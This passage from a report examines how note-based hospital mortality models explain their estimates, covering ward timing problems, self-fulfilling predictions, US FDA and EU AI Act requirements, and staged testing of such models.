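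The software matches each summary sentence to a source sentence by comparing vectors, and labels the summary sentence as verified if the similarity is at least 0.70. A false statement could plausibly pass, because two sentences can be similar but have opposite meanings. For example, "the patient was intubated" and "the patient was not intubated" share almost all their words. Each summary sentence links to only one source sentence, even if it combines facts from several.

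Finding the exact words that support a statement is harder than finding the right sentence. *MAPLE* (Chu, Damm and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 language models on summaries of medical trials. The best reached an F1 of 90.9% for citing the right sentences, while scores for the exact phrases ranged from 66.1% to 84.5%.

Links also can't show what a summary leaves out. *CARE* (Bedi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes software that marks unsupported sentences in a summary and important sentences in the record that the summary omits. It sets its thresholds using documents whose errors have been labelled. It aims to leave any unsupported sentence unmarked in no more than 15% of documents, and to miss on average no more than 15% of a document's omissions. These limits hold on average for similar documents, not for each patient, and the labels came from GPT-5.

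For summaries of hospital stays, the software marked about two sentences per summary and caught 86% of the unsupported ones. Finding omissions required far more reading, because the software marked 62% of the sentences in the original record. In a preliminary study with 75 reviews by clinicians, the share of omissions covered during the review rose from 50.4% to 79.0%, and the reviews took no longer. The share that clinicians detected themselves rose only to 60.3%, which means much of the gain came from omissions that the software had marked but the clinicians had not detected themselves.

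If a mortality model reads only the summary, the summary serves as the selected passage in a select-then-predict model. The prediction then depends only on the summary, but it doesn't take into account anything the summary omits.

### Compared with word highlights

| Design | What the clinician sees | What is certain | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word highlights | The note with coloured words | For most models, nothing without a test | How much the other words mattered |
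| Selected passages | A few passages | The classifier read nothing else | Why the selector chose them |
| Additive evidence | Snippets with scores | Each snippet's part in the estimate | Whether the snippets are true and complete |
| Typical patients | An earlier patient's record | The score depends on the distance to a prototype | Which similarities counted |
| Rationales and linked summaries | Sentences with quotations | The quoted words are in the record, if software has checked | Whether they affected the estimate |

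The designs also differ in whether a hospital can keep its existing mortality model. Selected passages, additive evidence and prototypes are part of the prediction model, so a hospital that wanted them would have to replace its model and validate the new one. A hospital can add highlights or written rationales to the model it already has. Rationales are the easiest to add because a language model can write one from the record and the predicted risk, without any information about how the mortality model reached its estimate.

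## What use on a ward would require

The mortality estimate depends on which notes staff have finished when the software runs, whichever kind of explanation a hospital chooses. Researchers usually work with records of completed stays, which contain every note, but on a ward staff often write about an event hours after it happens.

### One patient, one shift

Suppose a hospital recalculates each patient's risk of death whenever someone signs a note. This is how an invented patient's second day in intensive care might go.

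| Time | Event | Predicted risk |
|---|---|---|
| 07:00 | The night nurse signs a note: "intubated, sedated" | 40% |
| 08:15 | The team removes the breathing tube, but nobody has written this down yet | 40% |
| 09:00 | Doctors see the estimate on their round, with "intubated" highlighted | 40% |
| 11:40 | A doctor signs a progress note that includes a sentence copied from yesterday: "remains intubated" | 45% |
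| 14:30 | The day nurse signs a note: "extubated, talking with family" | 25% |

At 11:40 the predicted risk rises although the patient has improved. The highlight on "intubated" may correctly show that the word raised the estimate, but the word is more than three hours out of date. A display could show when each highlighted sentence first appeared in the record and mark text that matches an earlier note. Copying can also feed the model's output back into it. If a doctor writes "high predicted mortality" in the next note, the software will treat those words as new information about the patient.

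Some notes arrive too late to be useful. *Predicting seizure recurrence after an initial seizure-like episode from routine clinical notes* reports that, for the mortality task in MIMIC-III, staff had not finalised about 5% of clearly identified admission notes before the event the model was supposed to predict. It concludes that methods based on notes are poorly suited to short-term outcomes. That seems too sweeping for a prediction made after 48 hours, when most notes are ready. But the late notes matter disproportionately, because they probably belong to the patients who died soonest.

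A study can miss this problem if it sorts notes by the time they describe instead of the time staff signed them. The model then gets text it could not have had on the ward, and its AUROC looks better than it should.

### Who sees the estimate, and for how long

A nurse who sees a high estimate can repeat the vital signs, check how alert the patient is and call a doctor. The doctor can examine the patient, order tests or consult a specialist. Decisions about limiting treatment usually involve a senior doctor and the patient or family. The nurse can follow up on a highlighted phrase such as "less responsive overnight", but "comfort measures only" records a decision the staff already know about.

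Clinicians also differ in how long they have to read. Most of the physicians Sultanum and colleagues interviewed had two to ten minutes to prepare for a patient. An average ISeeU2 patient has 1,250 words of nursing notes, which take about five minutes to read at 240 words a minute. A doctor preparing for a round might have time for that, but a nurse answering an alarm probably doesn't and may read only the coloured words.

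False alarms use up much of this time. In the earlier example with 1,000 patients, the model raised 260 alarms, of which 180 were false. Spending five minutes on each alarm would take almost 22 hours, including 15 on false alarms.

### A prediction that confirms itself

A high estimate can help cause the death it predicts if it leads staff to limit treatment, for example by switching off a ventilator. This can make even a useless model look accurate. Suppose 1,000 patients would each have a 20% risk of death with full treatment. A model gives 500 of them, chosen at random, an estimate of 40% and gives the rest 20%. Staff limit treatment for a quarter of the patients with the higher estimate, all of whom die. About 40% of the higher-estimate group then die in total, compared with about 20% of the rest, so the death rates match the model's estimates.

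| | Estimate of 40% | Estimate of 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 500 | 500 |
| Deaths after staff limited treatment | 125 | 0 |
| Deaths despite full treatment | 75 | 100 |
| All deaths | 200 (40%) | 100 (20%) |

Both percentages turn out to be exactly right. The AUROC is 0.62, counting ties as half, although it would have been 0.5 if nobody had seen the estimates. There are also 100 more deaths than there would have been with full treatment. More generally, if $r$ is the risk with full treatment and $q$ is the share of patients whose treatment staff limit, all of whom die, then

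$$\text{observed death rate} = q + (1 - q)\,r$$

For the patients with the higher estimate, this is 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.20 = 0.40.

Staff would not act on the number alone, and limiting treatment is often what the patient wants. But an estimate that is too high does harm when it leads people to give up treatment they would have chosen if they had known the true risk. A convincing highlight could add to that harm, because the doctor could quote a highlighted passage about septic shock to the family even if it had not affected the estimate.

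If an accurate warning brings a team to the bedside and the patient survives, the warning looks like a false alarm in the record. Once staff start acting on a model's estimates, a hospital therefore can't judge the model simply by comparing those estimates with later deaths. Records from before the model have a similar problem, since doctors who expect a patient to die may give less treatment.

### The nearest deployed system

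A brief search found no hospital that runs a note-based mortality model and shows its staff the highlighted passages, although one may exist. This report therefore has no results from such a system.

The nearest system found is NYUTron, a BERT-type model for the NYU Langone hospitals in New York. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Health system-scale language models are all-purpose prediction engines*, trained it on 7.25 million notes and then fine-tuned it for five tasks. When predicting at admission whether a patient would die in hospital, it had an AUROC of 0.949 on notes from a later period than its training data. A comparison model that used measurements from standard intensive care scores had an AUROC about 0.07 lower. The 0.949 is also well above the usual results for intensive care notes. One likely reason is that NYUTron's data came from the whole hospital system, where patients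 admitted for minor surgery are easy to rank below those who are dying.

The mortality test used only past records. The team ran just one of the five tasks live, predicting whether a patient would return to hospital within 30 days. When a doctor signed a discharge note, software connected to the hospital's records passed it to the model. The trial had no comparison group and did not intervene in care. It shows that a hospital can connect a language model to its record system, but not how staff would respond to an estimate of mortality.

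Readmission is also more convenient to predict, because the discharge note is complete when the hospital needs the prediction. Even so, the seizure researchers have concerns about using such a model in practice. NYUTron cuts notes off at 512 tokens, while the median note in their data had 1,019. Many notes end with the treatment plan, so the model might never receive it. The researchers acknowledge that NYUTron's tokeniser may divide text differently, which would make the problem smaller.

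Mortality models that use measurements can face the same gap between research and use. *Explainable machine learning for predicting in-hospital mortality in acute heart failure*, a study from Vietnam, explains its model's predictions with SHAP but describes adding the model to hospital records as a future goal. The study lists steps that must come first, including testing the model on later patients and at other hospitals, checking that the data are available at the bedside, and considering alert fatigue.

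### The independent-review test in the United States

Section 360j of title 21 of the US Code exempts some decision support software from regulation as a medical device if it meets four conditions. The software must not analyse medical images or signals from tests and monitors. It must work with medical information, and it must support recommendations to a health professional. It must also enable that professional to "independently review the basis for such recommendations", so that the professional does not rely primarily on them when deciding about a patient.

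The Food and Drug Administration revised its interpretation of these conditions in January 2026 in *Clinical Decision Support Software*, which is not binding but describes which software the agency intends to regulate. Discharge summaries count as medical information, so a model that uses only notes could probably meet the conditions about data. But software that analyses hourly pulse and oxygen readings to warn of deterioration is a device, even if the readings come from the patient's record. Adding such measurements to a notes model usually makes it more accurate, but may also bring it under the device rules.

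The FDA's treatment of a risk score depends heavily on the score's purpose and the time available. The FDA does not intend to enforce device requirements for software that estimates the risk of death 90 days and one year after a lung transplant, if doctors use the estimate to plan care with the patient. But software that predicts death in hospital from near real-time measurements and guides immediate escalation of care remains a device.

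Software that supports urgent decisions fails the independent-review condition because the professional is unlikely to have time to check the basis for its recommendation. The FDA adds that people over-rely on software more when they have to act quickly. The 2022 version of the guidance put the limit on urgent decisions under the condition about recommendations. The law firm Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that moving the limit doesn't change the FDA's overall approach, and that the agency still hasn't clarified when a decision is time-critical.

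The same mortality model could thus count as a device when it sends alarms but might be exempt when it informs a planned conversation about goals of care, though even that exemption is doubtful. The transplant software uses published clinical evidence, and the FDA's leniency doesn't extend to versions that use data without an accepted role in the prediction. It may be hard to show that a neural network meets this standard when it can respond to any word in a nursing note.

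The FDA recommends that developers meet the review condition by identifying the inputs, describing in plain language how they built and tested the algorithm, and showing relevant facts about the patient, including missing or unexpected data. Text that the model cut off seems to belong in that last group. In one of the agency's examples, software that suggests follow-up after a mammogram fails the condition partly because doctors can't find out which key variables influenced the suggestions. Highlights are an obvious way to provide that information for a note.

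### The European AI Act

The AI Act sets duties for "high-risk" systems, and a mortality model could qualify in two ways. If it guides treatment, it would probably be a medical device, and most AI in such devices is likely to count as high-risk. Annex III of the Act separately lists high-risk uses, including emergency patient triage. The European Commission's *Essential Services* page gives the example of software that prioritises patients in an emergency department without making a clinical assessment or diagnosis.

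The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the duties to 2 December 2027 for systems on the Annex III list and to 2 August 2028 for medical devices and other regulated products. A system already in use on the relevant date is exempt unless its design changes significantly afterwards, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

Lawmakers considered moving medical devices out of the group to which these duties apply directly, but the final text kept them in, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk*. Hogan Lovells' *EU AI Act exemptions for medical devices* describes a separate reform the Commission proposed in December 2025, which would also change how the Act applies to these devices. Developers should check the outcome of that proposal before planning around the 2028 date.

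Under Article 13 of the Act, a high-risk system must be transparent enough for the hospital to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions must state the system's accuracy and limitations and, "where applicable", its ability to explain its output. Under Article 14, the developer must enable the people who oversee the system to stay aware that they may rely on it too much, interpret its output correctly and disregard it when they see fit.

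Article 86 of the EU AI Act lets patients ask for a clear explanation of the AI's role in a decision that seriously affects them, but only if the system is on the Annex III list. It doesn't cover a mortality model that is high-risk solely because it is a medical device. European data protection law also gives people a right to information about automated decisions. In *The Right to Understand in Health Care AI*, Ankolekar (2026) points out that this right rarely covers clinical AI, because a clinician usually makes the final decision. Neither law specifies what a meaningful explanation would be in clinical practice.

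### Could an unfaithful highlight satisfy the rules?

Read literally, both sets of rules exclude a highlight on the wrong passage. The American condition concerns the basis for a recommendation, and a doctor who examines the highlight on "septic shock" in the earlier example hasn't reviewed that basis, because "family meeting" produced most of the estimate. Article 14 requires that people can interpret the output correctly, and a highlight on the wrong passage leads them to misinterpret it.

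An unfaithful highlight could easily go unnoticed. In its guidance, the FDA asks for explanations that clinicians can understand and says that some developers may need usability tests, but it does not describe any test of whether the explanation matches the model. Clinicians in a usability test might well prefer the highlight on "septic shock" because it makes more medical sense. If the developer then concludes that the software is exempt, the device rules give the FDA no reason to examine the highlights before a hospital buys it. The government can still regulate exempt software after finding that it is reasonably likely to cause serious harm, but someone has to notice the harm first.

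The articles of the AI Act also contain no measure of faithfulness. Because of the words "where applicable", a developer might be able to comply without offering highlights, as long as the hospital can interpret the estimate in some other way. Technical standards could supply a measure, but the EU postponed the duties partly because those standards were late. Until a regulator sets a test, a hospital could ask the developer how much the estimate changes when the highlighted words are masked, compared with masking random words.

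### Testing in stages

A hospital can find many faults before the model affects anyone's care by first testing it on old notes from its own wards. For each prediction, the model would get only the text that staff had signed by that time. The hospital would also run the masking tests and planted shortcuts described earlier at this stage. If the highlights do no better than random words in these tests, there is no point in showing them to clinicians.

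The next step is to run the model on current patients without showing its output to anyone who treats them. This is the best chance to measure its accuracy, because the estimates can't yet influence treatment. The model may be less accurate on current patients than on old data. NYUTron's AUROC for readmission was 0.841 on notes from the same period as its training data, but 0.802 on later notes. The hospital can also count how many alarms each shift would receive, how often an important note arrived late and how many highlights fell on copied text. It should decide in advance what to do if the model gives a very high estimate for a patient whom staff consider stable.

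After that, clinicians can work through simulated cases that contain planted errors. For example, a researcher might insert an old sentence about intubation into the record of a stable patient, raising the predicted risk from 15% to 60%. The patient's true risk is unknown, but a clinician who notices the old sentence should move back towards 15%, and the researchers can measure whether highlights make this more likely. They should use the same model estimates with and without highlights, and ask for the clinician's own estimate before showing the model's. Some cases should include highlights that look sensible but are unfaithful.

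Such an experiment needs more participants than most of the studies so far have had. Suppose clinicians without highlights follow 50% of the wrong estimates, and the researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 40%. At the usual 5% significance level, they need about 385 decisions on wrong estimates in each group, or about 50 clinicians per group if each judges eight. The real number would be higher because decisions by the same person tend to be alike.

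A trial on real wards would make sense only after that. It would randomly assign each ward to show staff the estimate with highlights, show the estimate alone, or keep the estimate hidden. Assigning whole wards is better than assigning single patients, because a doctor who learns from the highlights on one patient may treat the next one differently. The trial should record deaths and what staff did after seeing an estimate, such as how soon they examined the patient and whether they limited treatment. Fewer deaths would be a clear success if the estimate is used as an alarm, but if it is used to prompt goals-of-care conversations, it matters more whether patients received the treatment they wanted.

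The wards where staff can't see the estimates can also reveal self-fulfilling predictions. In the example with the random model, 20% of patients with an estimate of 40% would die on those wards, compared with 40% on the other wards. Without that comparison, the model would look perfectly calibrated.

Detecting a change in deaths takes a very large trial. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in mortality from 10% to 9%, researchers need about 13,500 patients in each group, and more if they assign whole wards instead of individual patients. The Boston hospital that supplied the MIMIC-III data would take over six years to treat enough patients for just two groups, so several hospitals would have to take part. A smaller trial could show whether highlights change decisions, but it could easily miss a difference of one death per 100 patients.
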